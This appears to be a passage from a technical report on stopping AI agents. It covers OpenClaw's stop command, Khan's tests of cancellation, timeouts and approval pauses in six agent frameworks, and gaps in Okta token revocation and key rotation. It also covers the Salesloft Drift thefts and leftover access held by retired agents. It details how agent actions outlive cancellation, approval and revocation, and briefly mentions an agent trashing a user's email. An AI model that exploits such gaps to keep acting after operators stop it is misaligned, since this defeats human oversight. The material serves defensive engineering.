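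Linux and macOS have two main signals for ending a process. SIGTERM asks the program to exit, and a well-written program finishes what it is writing and closes its files first. SIGKILL makes the operating system end the process immediately, and the program can't respond. According to GitHub's advisory *GHSA-3298-56P6-RPW2* (2026), "!stop" sent only SIGKILL. OpenClaw had already fixed this fault in one place by sending SIGTERM, waiting three seconds by default, and using SIGKILL only if the process was still alive. But "!stop" was using an old copy of the code in another file. That copy also marked the process as exited right after sending the signal, without checking that it had.

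The advisory warns of half-written files and databases, abandoned lock files, and skipped security steps such as completing an audit log. Its evidence is a test script written to leave a note when it received SIGTERM. The note never appeared, which confirms that the script did not receive the signal, but the test did not damage any real data.

Whether to kill a process immediately or wait depends on what it is doing. Yue's agent was trashing email, so waiting three more seconds would have lost more of it. If an agent is halfway through reorganizing a database, an immediate kill may do more harm than waiting. The owner may not know which is safer, especially if the agent wrote the script.

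One compromise is to cut off the process's access to whatever it is damaging, then send SIGTERM, and send SIGKILL if it is still running a few seconds later. During those seconds the process can tidy its local files but can't delete more mail. This works less well if the clean-up needs the same access, for example to release a lock in a remote database. The owner can also freeze a process with a third signal, SIGSTOP, and inspect it before deciding whether to end it. Freezing is only a temporary measure, because a frozen process keeps any locks it holds and continues from the same point if something resumes it.

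The two-signal method also needs a program that keeps running long enough to send the second signal. In OpenClaw's corrected code, that program is the gateway. If the gateway exits during the three-second wait, a process that ignores SIGTERM may never receive SIGKILL. An outside supervisor can wait and send the second signal instead, but the stop must be marked as deliberate, or the supervisor may restart the process after the forced kill, as Railway did with the deleted worker.

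## Six agent frameworks tested on cancellation, timeouts and pauses

Killing every process on the host is a last resort. Developers usually build an agent on a framework, a library that supplies the control loop and connects the model to its tools. Many frameworks offer gentler ways to halt a run, such as a cancel command, a time limit, or a pause that waits for a person's approval. In *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026, independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested whether these controls stop an agent's actions in six open-source frameworks and found that none passed every test.

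Five of the six frameworks run in Python: LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The sixth, LangGraph.js, is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. Khan tested releases including LangGraph 1.2.7, CrewAI 1.15.1 and LangGraph.js 1.4.7.

Khan tested each framework against four expectations. While a run waits for approval, none of its consequential actions should take effect. If the person refuses approval, the action should never happen. When the run resumes, it should not repeat an action that has already happened. After a cancellation or a timeout, nothing further from that run should take effect.

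The main tests use no language model. Khan scripted the agent's plan and replaced its tools with code that adds a line to a log, then compared the log with what the framework reported. If a line appears after the framework has reported a cancellation, a model can't have caused it. Scripting also makes the tests repeatable, since a model might choose a different plan each time. Khan got the same verdicts in at least three computing environments.

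### Cancelling a task but not its thread

Agents spend much of their time waiting for replies from models and outside services, so Python frameworks run many tasks on one thread and switch to another task whenever one has to wait. This works only if each tool gives up control while it waits. An ordinary email library doesn't, and would block every other task until the mail server answered, so the framework runs it on a separate worker thread while the agent's task waits for the result.

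Cancellation ends the waiting task but not the worker thread. Python interrupts the task where it is waiting, but the thread is running ordinary code that receives no interruption and does not check for one. In this invented timeline, an operator cancels the refund agent just after it starts sending an email.

| Time | Agent's task | Worker thread | Status the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Hands over the email and waits | Starts connecting to the mail server | Running |
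| 10:00:02 | Ends when the operator cancels | Still connecting | Cancelled |
| 10:00:05 | Already ended | Sends the email | Cancelled |

The thread is now orphaned work. Khan found this failure in all five Python frameworks. Killing the whole process at 10:00:02 would have ended the thread, but also any other customers' runs in the same process.

A tool written in Python's asynchronous style does not run in a separate thread, so Python can interrupt the tool itself at its next wait. Khan tested this in LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK, and cancellation worked in all three. Two email tools that look identical to the operator can therefore behave differently after a cancellation if only one of them is asynchronous. In LangGraph.js, even an asynchronous tool finished after the framework had acknowledged the cancellation, because JavaScript cannot interrupt an operation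 that is already pending.

This limit also exists outside the six frameworks. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults in multi-agent systems, lists the same behaviour for AutoGen 0.7.5, another Microsoft framework. Cancellation stops asynchronous tools, but synchronous ones run to the end.

Tool developers can avoid much of the problem by making the tool check for cancellation before each action. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on software for running agents across cloud and local machines, compares runs with and without this check, using a twelve-stage job that wrote a record at every stage. Each of the 24 runs was cancelled after its third record. Runs that checked before each write stopped there, while the others wrote all twelve records, eight or nine of them after the system had responded to the cancellation. A tool that checks still can't respond to a cancellation while it is waiting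 on a long call to an outside service.

### Timeouts that arrive before the action does

A timeout can fail in the same way. Suppose the refund agent gives its payment tool 30 seconds. The framework reports a timeout when the 30 seconds are up, but the payment still goes through four seconds later.

This can do more damage than a late email, because software often treats a timeout as a failure and tries again, so the customer may get two refunds. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists such duplicates among eight ways an agent's actions can end up inconsistent with its task. After a timeout, the agent's software may be unable to tell whether the payment went through. It needs the payment service either to report this or to recognize the second request as a repeat, and many tool interfaces offer neither.

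LlamaIndex Workflows passed the timeout test. LangGraph.js reported a timeout, but the action still took effect. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run in the tested releases, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program and got the same failure. Those two results therefore reflect Python's behavior as much as the frameworks'.

CrewAI reported the timeout only after the tool had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and then received an error for an action that had succeeded. A retry would repeat the action.

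The OpenAI Agents SDK stopped asynchronous tools on time and raised an error when given a time limit for a synchronous one. The developer then has to rewrite the tool or do without the limit, which is inconvenient, but they discover the problem while building the agent, before it can refund a customer twice in deployment.

### Approval pauses that hold one branch

Frameworks can run several actions in parallel, each on its own branch. Suppose the refund agent proposes a refund that needs a manager's approval and, in the same step, an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The refund branch pauses for approval, while the email branch sends its message. The manager rejects the refund five minutes later, but the customer already has the email promising it.

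A faster response from the manager wouldn't have stopped the neighbouring action, because LangGraph runs parallel branches in rounds and finishes the current round before it returns control to the program that shows the manager the request. Khan tried pauses of five lengths, from zero to two seconds, and the neighbouring action went through in all 20 runs at each length.

All five frameworks that support approval before an action failed this test. CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so Khan left it out of the comparison.

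To find when the failure occurs, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval pause and up to three actions. All 577 actions in the same round as the pause took effect during the pause. The 331 parallel actions due in later rounds all waited, as did the 363 actions that followed the approval on the same branch.

These counts narrow Khan's complaint that the frameworks don't hold a refund until it is approved, as an operator who requires approval would expect. In LangGraph, the refund does wait if the approval comes directly before it on the same branch. The failure affects a developer who assumes that the pause stops the whole run, or who puts the approval and the refund on different branches. A maintainer could fairly reply that parallel branches are supposed to be independent. Khan accepts that in general they should be, and leaves it to maintainers to say whether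 each behaviour is a bug or a design choice.

### Actions repeated when a run resumes

An approved run can also go wrong. Suppose a single step in the refund agent pays $40 and then asks the manager whether to send a replacement kettle too. When the manager says yes five minutes later, LangGraph reruns the step from its beginning, so it pays another $40 before it reaches the approval and sends the kettle.

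LangGraph's documentation describes this restart, and Khan reproduced the double action in both the Python and JavaScript versions. In the 1,000 random workflows, LangGraph reran the step containing the approval every time but did not repeat actions from other completed steps. A developer can therefore avoid the second refund by putting the payment in an earlier step.

Another option is to wrap the payment in what LangGraph calls a task. A resumed run then retrieves the task's saved result instead of repeating the work, according to *durable execution*, a documentation page from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph.

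The other frameworks that Khan tested on this point keep finished work when a run resumes. He found that Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK include the results of completed turns in their saved state. LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* page says that completed steps don't run again, but a step that was under way when the program saved its state restarts from the beginning. An agent that makes a payment and then fails partway through the same step could therefore pay twice in LlamaIndex too.

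Khan (2026) tested newer releases in an August follow-up, *Resume Means Resume*, and found that LangGraph 1.2.9 did not repeat recorded work after an approval pause but did repeat it after a forced kill. An operator who kills a misbehaving agent and later lets it resume could therefore cause it to repeat a payment it had already made. CrewAI 1.15.2 also repeated completed work when restored from a checkpoint, although it is documented as resuming "without re-running completed work".

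The follow-up found that an action can also be duplicated without a crash. If several processes resume the same paused run at once, each may carry out the approved action. In all ten trials with two processes on separate machines, both carried it out. If a shop runs its agent on two servers for reliability, one click on "approve" could result in two refunds.

### Results by framework

In the table, "failed" means that an action took effect when, by Khan's expectations, it should not have. Rejection has no column because its results follow from the approval test. If a neighbouring action has already happened, a rejection can't prevent it.

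| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Repeated action on resumption | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Failed | Failed | Failed with a worker thread; sound with an asynchronous tool | Failed, using a deadline set outside the framework |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Failed | Sound | Failed with a worker thread | Sound |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Failed | Sound | Failed with a worker thread; sound with an asynchronous tool | Failed, using a deadline set outside the framework |
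| OpenAI Agents SDK | Failed | Sound | Failed with a worker thread; sound with an asynchronous tool | Sound with an asynchronous tool; refuses a limit on a synchronous one |
| CrewAI | Not comparable; review follows the action | Not tested | Failed with a worker thread | Reports the timeout only after the action has taken effect |
| LangGraph.js | Failed | Failed | Failed with an asynchronous tool | Failed |

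Khan couldn't test CrewAI on resumption because it was unable to save the state of an agent that had tools.

Three frameworks resumed without repeating completed work, and two handled timeouts properly or refused the unsafe setting, which shows that some of these failures are avoidable. But no framework that runs tools on worker threads could stop a thread, and none that offers approval before an action held back the neighbouring branch.

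Moving to a durable-execution engine, the recovery software that Restate recommends for long-running agents, would solve only part of this. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used engine of this type, and it did not repeat a completed action even when he forced it to replay a run's full history. But a neighbouring action still ran during an approval pause, and tools could finish after a cancellation or timeout. According to Temporal's documentation, cancellation depends on the tool's cooperation. A tool that sent Temporal regular signals, called heartbeats, received the cancellation through them and stopped.

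These findings all come from a single-author preprint by Khan, who also designed the proposed repair. The test programs are minimal, so the table shows what the frameworks permit but not how often working agents fail. Khan did not test closed, hosted agent platforms because outsiders can't observe their internal workings closely enough.

### How often a model sets off the approval failure

Khan made several attempts to estimate the frequency, and the resulting numbers measure different things.

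For the main comparison, Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools, and ran each model 100 times per task. He counted how often the model requested the consequential action in the same turn as a lookup. He stopped each run before the consequential tool could do anything, so the results are rates of risky plans. GPT-4o had the highest overall rate, at 14 per cent, followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 4 per cent. DeepSeek V4-flash never produced such a plan. Rates varied widely between tasks. On one clean-up task, GPT-4o produced the risky plan in 75 of 100 runs, and Llama produced it in 57 of the 63 runs in which it used the consequential tool.

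The way a request reaches the model can distort these rates. Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama models scored close to zero when Khan reached them through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many models. He then gave them only harmless tools, and they still never requested two tools at once, so the low scores could not be evidence of caution. He tested the three model families again through other services.

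The 215 leaks in 1,200 runs come from a test that connected four live models to LangGraph and let a harmless action take effect. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of the leaks, Llama for 56, Claude for 26 and DeepSeek for none. Khan used only the three tasks most likely to produce the risky plan. His test workflow also put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another, which guaranteed that every risky plan would leak, and all of them did. The total therefore counts how often these models proposed the risky plan on those tasks. It confirms that the chain from model to action works as described, but it is not a failure rate for agents in use.

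Khan then looked at ordinary tasks he had not written, from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for retailers and airlines. GPT-4o and Claude made 71 batches of tool requests that included a consequential action, and none also included a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information before acting.

In nine of its 52 batches, however, GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together, and approving or rejecting one would not have controlled the others. Claude never did this. In a separate set of tasks that called for two actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. How often an agent is exposed to this failure seems to depend heavily on its tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

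For evidence from real use, Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports by other people that matched the failures he had found. Six concern repeated actions, five concern parallel approvals and two concern cancellation. Thirteen is a lower bound, and we can't calculate a failure rate from it because nobody knows how many runs went well. LangGraph has the largest tracker, which makes its faults more visible.

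The reports support some of Khan's findings better than others. One user's LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after cancellation, as in his test. The five reports on parallel approvals describe LangGraph mishandling several approval requests at once, but none describes an action going out while a person was still deciding. Khan ranks this failure as the most serious, though it has the least support from real use. He suggests that operators may not notice such an action or may blame the tool, which is possible but hard to check.

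### Fixes so far

LangGraph's maintainers have acknowledged part of the approval problem. When two approvals are pending in one step, answering one makes the step run again, because LangGraph doesn't record which request the answer belongs to. The maintainers opened an issue about this, merged a partial fix for single approvals, and closed three related bugs in January 2026. When Khan checked in July, the general problem was still open as an enhancement request. The obvious workaround is to require approval before every consequential action, but a developer who does this may well end up with two approvals pending in the same step.

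Khan reported a separate LangGraph fault as issue #8039. According to LangChain's documentation, the "sync" setting saves each checkpoint before the next step starts. Khan found that this setting did not guarantee the order in which LangGraph saved a task's results and the checkpoint that followed. After a crash at the same point in the run, one machine repeated the action and another did not. Other developers reproduced the fault on different systems, and three proposed code changes would correct the order.

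By August, LangGraph 1.2.9 had fixed two other faults that earlier releases had introduced, according to Khan's follow-up. CrewAI has changed less on these points. *Airlock* lists release 1.15.28 as still having no stop or cancel command and still running human review after the action.

### A gate in front of every action

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the agent and leaves the frameworks unchanged. Before acting, each tool has to send it a request for permission that identifies the run and the action. The gate refuses if the operator has cancelled the run, if the gate has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected it. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until someone decides. Otherwise it releases the action.

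With this check in place, the email thread in the earlier timeline would still be running at 10:00:05, but the gate would refuse its request to send. It would also refuse a resumed step that tried to pay the same $40 again, provided the repeated payment carried the same identifier. Khan added the gate to all six frameworks, and it blocked every failure he had found in them. It also stopped all 215 leaks when he repeated those runs.

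The gate's delay is small, at about 0.05 milliseconds per request on the same machine. Saving its decisions to disk, so that they survive a crash, raises this to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, still far less than a typical model call. Khan also ran 20 retail conversations from τ-bench through the gate with automatic approval. The gate released all 20 legitimate changes the agent tried to make, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. The sample is too small to detect rare mistakes.

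SoundGate does a similar job to the fencing number in the refund agent's order database, but it checks a request before it leaves for the outside service, so it can be used with a mail provider that will never add its own check. As with a lease, though, the tool can pause after the check, and a cancellation during that pause comes too late. Khan acknowledges that the gate cannot recall an action it has released. A check at the receiving end can still reject such an action, as it did in the tests in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026).

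A crash can create the opposite risk. The gate records a payment as released before the payment happens. If the tool crashes in between, the gate will refuse the next attempt as a duplicate, leaving the customer unpaid. Trofimov and Novikov argue that, in general, only better information from the outside service can settle such cases. They surveyed 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and found that its standard labels could not fully express any of the guarantees an agent would need.

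The repair also depends on every consequential action passing through the gate. Wrapping a tool takes only 22 lines of Python, but the developer has to find every tool that needs it, which Khan calls the real burden of adopting the gate. Any tool the developer misses runs without a check. Khan formally verified a model of the gate's decision rules, but those mathematical proofs can't show that a developer has wrapped every tool.

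On Linux, an operator can enforce the condition by blocking the tools' network access to everything except the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach an outside service. An email tool would need a relay on the gate's side, because it could no longer reach the mail server directly. Tools that act through shared files or other programs on the same machine need separate restrictions. If the gate goes down, wrapped tools must not act until it returns, so the shop's valid refunds would stop along with any faulty ones.

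## What disabling an agent in Okta leaves working, and what token revocation and rotation contain

An operator who can't put a gate in front of every tool can try to withdraw the agent's access through an identity provider, the service that signs a company's employees and programs in to its other software. Okta, a large identity provider, has had a product called Okta for AI Agents on general sale since April 2026. It gives each agent its own record and credentials, and Okta calls deactivating an agent "an instant kill switch" on the product page.

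The procedure in Okta's June 2026 support article is slower. Nothing triggers it automatically, so an administrator has to disable three records: the agent, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but those it already holds stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the manual steps.

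The records matter at different steps in obtaining a token. According to Okta's developer page *AI agents*, an agent proves its identity with a cryptographic key and obtains a signed statement from Okta's main authorization server. It then exchanges the statement at a second authorization server for an access token to a particular resource. The linked application connects the agent to the people who use it. Disabling the records blocks this exchange, but it doesn't stop a mail provider or payment service from accepting a token issued earlier.

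Okta's list of status types states that deactivation also leaves an agent's credentials, including its key, unchanged. If somebody reactivates the record, a leftover runtime that has kept retrying may well regain access. According to Okta's *Update AI agents*, an administrator can't deactivate or delete an agent's only active credential. Deleting the agent removes it from Okta but not from the platform that runs it, and Okta doesn't allow deletion of agents imported from another platform.

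When Okta announced the product in March 2026, it claimed that it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent misbehaved. The support article, published three months later, describes revocation as a separate action, so an administrator who relied on the announcement might not revoke the tokens.

SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance* reported in September 2026 that Okta planned a kill switch that would revoke active tokens and end sessions when an administrator deactivates an agent. There is no sign that Okta had released it by mid-November. The feature is missing from Okta's *New AI release highlights* (2026), which runs to the end of July, and from its release notes for November 12 (Okta, 2026). Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an outside list, has no such entry for September to November.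 Its closest entry is a November product for customer-facing agents that includes session revocation, with no detail on whether deactivation triggers it. Until Okta documents a change, administrators should treat revoking the tokens as a fourth step.

GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for another agent gateway, describes a command labelled as a permanent kill switch that also leaves existing tokens valid until they expire.

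### Two ways to check a token

A service may keep accepting a token after an administrator revokes it. Many access tokens are self-contained, meaning the issuer writes the agent's identity, permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it with a private key. The receiving service can verify the signature with the matching public key and read the expiry time itself, which is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But a service that never contacts the issuer can't find out that the issuer has revoked the token. According to Identity Authority's glossary entry *Token Revocation*, such a token may pass verification until it expires unless the service also checks for revocation.

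The other method is for the service to send the token to the issuer, which replies that it is active or inactive. This is called introspection in OAuth, the family of standards that most online services use to give programs access. A revocation takes effect at the next request, but every request requires an extra call to the issuer. If the issuer is offline, the service has to either refuse everyone or let requests through unchecked.

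Many services compromise by asking the issuer whether a token is valid and reusing the answer for a short time. The OAuth introspection standard permits this, although a revoked token keeps working until the saved answer expires.

Two services can check the same token in different ways, so a revocation may take effect immediately at the database and an hour later at the mail provider. A company that both issues and checks its tokens can avoid this problem, which is presumably why resetting a bot's token at Discord cut off duhby's leftover copy.

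### How long an agent can keep acting

Suppose the refund agent performs two actions a second, and an administrator disables it at 10:00. It holds a 60-minute access token issued at 09:55, which the order database validates locally. The token works until 10:55, so the agent can perform another 6,600 actions in the remaining 55 minutes (3,300 seconds). The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

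| How the service decides | Last moment the agent gets in | Time left after 10:00 | Actions possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks a 60-minute token from 09:55 by itself | 10:55 | 55 minutes | 6,600 |
| Checks a 5-minute token from 09:55 by itself | 10:00 | None | 0 |
| Checks a 5-minute token issued just before 10:00 by itself | 10:05 | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Asks the issuer, reuses each answer for 30 seconds; token revoked at 10:00 | 10:00:30 | 30 seconds | 60 |
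| Accepts a 12-hour cloud session, obtained at 10:50 with the 60-minute token | 22:50 | 12 hours 50 minutes | 92,400 |

The zero in the second row is the result of lucky timing. A busy agent renews its token every few minutes, so an operator should assume that the current token was issued just before the stop. In that case, a 5-minute token allows 600 actions after the stop and a 60-minute token allows 7,200.

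The 30-second figure applies only if the administrator revokes the token as well as disabling the agent. Under the procedure in Okta's support article, an unrevoked token remains valid, so the issuer would keep reporting it as active until 10:55.

The standard for JSON Web Tokens, the usual format for self-contained tokens, also lets a service accept a token for a few minutes after it expires, in case the service's clock differs from the issuer's. This adds little to the life of a 60-minute token but could nearly double that of a 5-minute one.

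OAuth sets no single lifetime for all access tokens, but its 2012 standard for bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, recommends an hour or less. OAuth gives no such figure for refresh tokens, though its 2025 security guidance recommends that they expire after a period of inactivity. This helps when an agent has stopped, but not when it is still running, because each renewal counts as activity.

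The last row of the table covers a second credential that the agent obtained with the first. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can exchange a token from an outside identity provider for temporary credentials attached to a role, which is a set of permissions. These credentials last one hour by default, and an administrator can allow up to 12 hours. AWS doesn't check with the identity provider each time the program uses them. In the example, the agent makes the exchange five minutes before its token expires, and the new credentials last until 22:50.

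An AWS administrator can end such sessions early by giving the role a rule that refuses credentials issued before a chosen time. If the agent's original token still works, the agent can exchange it again for newer credentials that the rule accepts, so the administrator has to block the exchange first.

Other services also create their own sessions, such as a browser login or the database connections that outlived a password change in prashantgit's case. The remaining exposure therefore lasts as long as any service still accepts a surviving credential. An operator can estimate the number of actions still possible by multiplying that time by the rate of action per copy and the number of copies still running. A single payment key with no expiry date makes the exposure unlimited, however soon the other tokens expire.

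Emergency controls often cover only one type of credential, which makes others easy to miss. Buildkite, a service for building and testing software, offers two such controls. Buildkite's *Require SSO sign-in again for your organization* describes one that ends sessions people opened through their identity provider but leaves API and OAuth tokens working. Its *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes the other, which revokes OAuth access and refresh tokens but not personal API tokens, browser sessions, or OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token. An administrator who uses both still has to revoke the API tokens separately.

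The problem grows when an agent uses several companies' services. Many businesses remove accounts through SCIM, a standard that lets an identity provider tell each connected service to delete a user. SecureAuth's *Your agent does not log in*, a blog post from an identity vendor, describes an agent that stores refresh tokens for GitHub, Google, Jira and Slack. Each token remains valid until its service processes the deletion, but the administrator's dashboard turns green as soon as the identity provider has sent the requests. SecureAuth says the delay can range from five minutes to however long it takes someone to notice a fault at one of the services. The post gives no measurements, but the mechanism is sound. The hosting cases involved the same dashboard error, with containers instead of accounts.

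### What rotation leaves running

Operators usually rotate a key when they suspect it has leaked. Rotation is meant to replace a credential without interrupting the work that depends on it, so it is a poor way to stop that work.

When operators rotate a key, they often keep the old one working alongside the new one on purpose. *How to Revoke Agent Access Without Breaking Your Pipeline*, a guide from ATXP, a company that sells accounts for agents, recommends creating a new key, giving it to the agent, testing it and only then revoking the old one. This is sensible if a key may have leaked and the agent is behaving normally. If the agent is doing damage, the guide recommends disabling its account immediately.

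A leftover runtime also keeps working after rotation if it fetches each new key, and some identity products now automate key updates. In October 2026, according to Releasebot, Okta added a way to register an agent by giving the web address of a file that its developer maintains. The developer uses the file to control how the agent proves its identity, and Okta picks up new keys without an administrator exchanging them manually. This removes a tedious job and a reason to share keys. But a forgotten copy on the developer's server will keep authenticating after every rotation if it has access to each new private key.

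The runtime may also still have access through another credential. South points out that an agent often reaches a service through an intermediate tool server, which must then authenticate separately to the service, commonly through custom code. If the shop rotates the key that the refund agent uses at the tool server, the server still has its own key for the payment service, and a job it started for the old instance can keep issuing refunds. A temporary cloud session can likewise outlast the token that the agent exchanged for it.

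Refresh token rotation can expose a duplicate agent. Some OAuth servers issue a new refresh token at each renewal and cancel the previous one. If two copies of an agent start with the same refresh token, the second copy to renew presents a cancelled token. Under OAuth's security guidance, the server then revokes the current token too, because it can't tell which copy is legitimate. Neither copy can renew after that, so the operator loses the copy they wanted to keep along with the leftover one. Copies that share a token store and always read the latest token don't trigger this revocation.

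Rotating or revoking an agent's credentials does not end a process, reverse a payment or cancel work that a service has already accepted. When an operator disables an agent's account at ATXP, calls already in progress still finish. A payment service that accepted a batch of refunds at 09:59 may send the money at 10:20, even if the agent's key has been rotated or revoked in the meantime.

What the process does after a refusal depends on its code, and a poorly chosen error message can cause confusion. ATXP returns error 402, which normally means "payment required", both when an agent is disabled and when its balance runs out. The guide's sample code handles an exhausted balance by requesting more money, so an agent built that way and disabled in an emergency might send its operator a request to top up its account.

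### One key for several agents

ATXP's guide warns against giving several agents the same key, because the operator then has to stop all of them or none. Suppose the shop runs ten agents on one payment key, and the refund agent starts paying people twice. Revoking the key stops the duplicate refunds, but it also stops the nine agents that collect payments and pay suppliers. If an hour's interruption costs the shop $5,000 and the duplicate refunds cost $2,400 an hour, the owner may decide to let the refunds continue while looking for the faulty process. If the refund agent had its own key, the owner could revoke that key without interrupting the other nine.

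For operators who share a key, ATXP suggests removing the agent from its servers by hand and rotating the key later, during planned maintenance. But removing the agent this way requires finding every copy of it.

This advice is sound, although ATXP has a commercial interest in it because it sells separate accounts. Two copies of the refund agent would still share a key, so cutting off only the forgotten copy requires a separate credential for each instance.

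Agents can share other parts of an identity system too. Releasebot's October entries list an Okta option to put several custom tool servers behind one authorization server. If an administrator follows the support article and disables that authorization server to stop one agent, every other agent that gets its tokens there presumably loses access. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes a similar choice of scope, in which an administrator can disable a single agent's identity or a blueprint, the template behind a group of identities.

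### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Revoking everything is hard when one product holds credentials for many services. The largest public example is a theft by outsiders in August 2025, which involved no leftover agent. The product was Drift, a chat assistant for business websites, which is owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Drift held OAuth tokens for its clients' accounts at Salesforce, Google and other providers so that it could look up customers and record conversations.

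Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported on August 26, 2025 that attackers had used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. In its early notices, Salesloft told clients who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected.

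Google corrected that on August 28, when it reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration, and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the connection between Workspace and Drift. It advised all of Drift's clients to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5.

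Google's researchers told reporters that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. That figure doesn't show how many of them lost data.

The Salesforce tokens were revoked first because the first known misuse was in Salesforce. But Salesloft later explained that the attackers had taken the tokens from Drift's own cloud environment, which also held credentials for its other integrations. It would have been safer to revoke Drift's access to everything it could reach. If an agent's only visible symptom is a faulty refund but it also holds a mailbox token, its operator faces the same choice of whether to revoke that token too.

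Revoking every Drift token would still have left some access open. The attackers searched the stolen Salesforce records for passwords and keys that people had pasted into support cases, including AWS access keys. Only the clients who owned these credentials could revoke them, much as Moltbook's users had to replace the OpenAI keys exposed in their agents' messages.

### Sending a revocation to every service

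Faster methods are meant to notify services of a revocation instead of waiting for tokens to expire. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one company's system to send security events to another's. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the events, such as the end of a user's session. The sender can push events, or the receiver can poll for them. The foundation approved final versions of both standards in September 2025.

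Adoption is proceeding one application at a time. Okta's version, Universal Logout, signs a user out of supported applications, and each application decides what access to end. The response from Axonius, a security-software company, is fairly complete. According to its *Configuring Okta Universal Logout*, it ends the user's sessions and revokes their API tokens. Okta's November 12 release notes add Suppleo to the list of supported applications.

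Signing out an employee may not stop an agent that works for them. Okta's *Universal Logout revocations* marks session cookies, refresh tokens and access tokens as cleared in all four circumstances it covers. In none of them does it mark as cleared the tokens from custom authorization servers, which issue access tokens to agents.

A second proposal, Global Token Revocation, would let an administrator's system name an identity and have the receiving server revoke all of that identity's tokens. The existing OAuth revocation standard requires a program to supply the specific token it wants cancelled, which an administrator who has lost track of a runtime usually doesn't have. Okta already uses requests of the proposed type for Universal Logout, but Identity Authority describes the proposal as a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, with its scope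 and adoption unsettled.

Both methods still depend on what happens after the message arrives. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this with eight gateways in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. The gateways were programs that checked an agent's permission before passing its requests to a file store or a database, and they kept a local record of who was allowed in. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver updated four gateways.

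The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its four gateways. The receiver still stored the revocation and acknowledged it, so Keycloak had no indication of a failure. But the gateways kept the old permission and let through 112 of 225 test requests in each of 30 rounds. Each request they let through created a file or a database row. The result was the same in 30 rounds on a second set of machines. With the link working, the gateways let no test requests through.

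The researchers assigned 112 of the 225 requests to the blocked gateways, so that share reflects the layout they chose and isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails. They also wrote the receivers and gateways themselves.

In a further test, an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini chose its own actions, and its access was revoked after its first tool call. When the gateways received the revocation, they refused all 31 later calls across 20 runs. When the revocation was blocked from reaching the gateways, the agents made 344 more calls and changed files or databases 145 times. Much of the difference in the number of calls is because agents tend to give up early when a call is refused.

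Polling did not help once the receiver had acknowledged a pushed message, because Keycloak then treated it as delivered and had nothing left to send. Liu and colleagues propose calling a revocation complete only when every known gateway has confirmed it and separate checks on the files and databases have found no further changes over a set period. They compared this rule with simpler ones on eight constructed cases, only one of which was actually complete. A rule that relied on the receiver storing the message accepted all eight as complete. A rule that waited for every gateway's confirmation still accepted six, partly because a gateway can confirm a revocation after it has already let a request through.

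Their rule can't cover a gateway that nobody has registered, and collecting the confirmations takes work. Global Token Revocation includes an optional notice of completion, but Liu and colleagues point out that it covers the issuer's own tokens, not the gateways that may have saved an earlier decision.

A company can avoid some of this delay by checking permission on every action. Okta's Agent Gateway sits between agents and the tools they call. SC Media's *Okta introduces AI agent runtime gateway for enhanced identity security* reported its launch in October 2026 and describes it as deciding whether to authorize each action when the agent attempts it. If the gateway reads the agent's current status each time, it can refuse the next call even if the agent's token has 55 minutes left. A gateway that saves decisions, like those in the experiment, loses this advantage. An agent that holds a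 direct key to the payment service can also bypass the gateway, so the operator must first find and revoke that key.

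## Retired agents whose access was never removed

An operator who disables a misbehaving agent has good reason to check that it has stopped. The check seems less urgent when a company drops an agent because few people used it, and the agent can still have access after everyone has forgotten about it.

Pan's *Credentials Residue* describes a hypothetical company that retires an agent that summarized meetings. The company deletes the agent's code but doesn't remove its permission to read Google Workspace. Six months later, a security auditor asks why an application still has that access. Nobody recognizes the application's name, and searches of the code and deployment files find nothing. Eventually a former product manager remembers the agent. The agent also left behind a cloud database account, a search index, alerts, dashboards and a test dataset full of customer transcripts.

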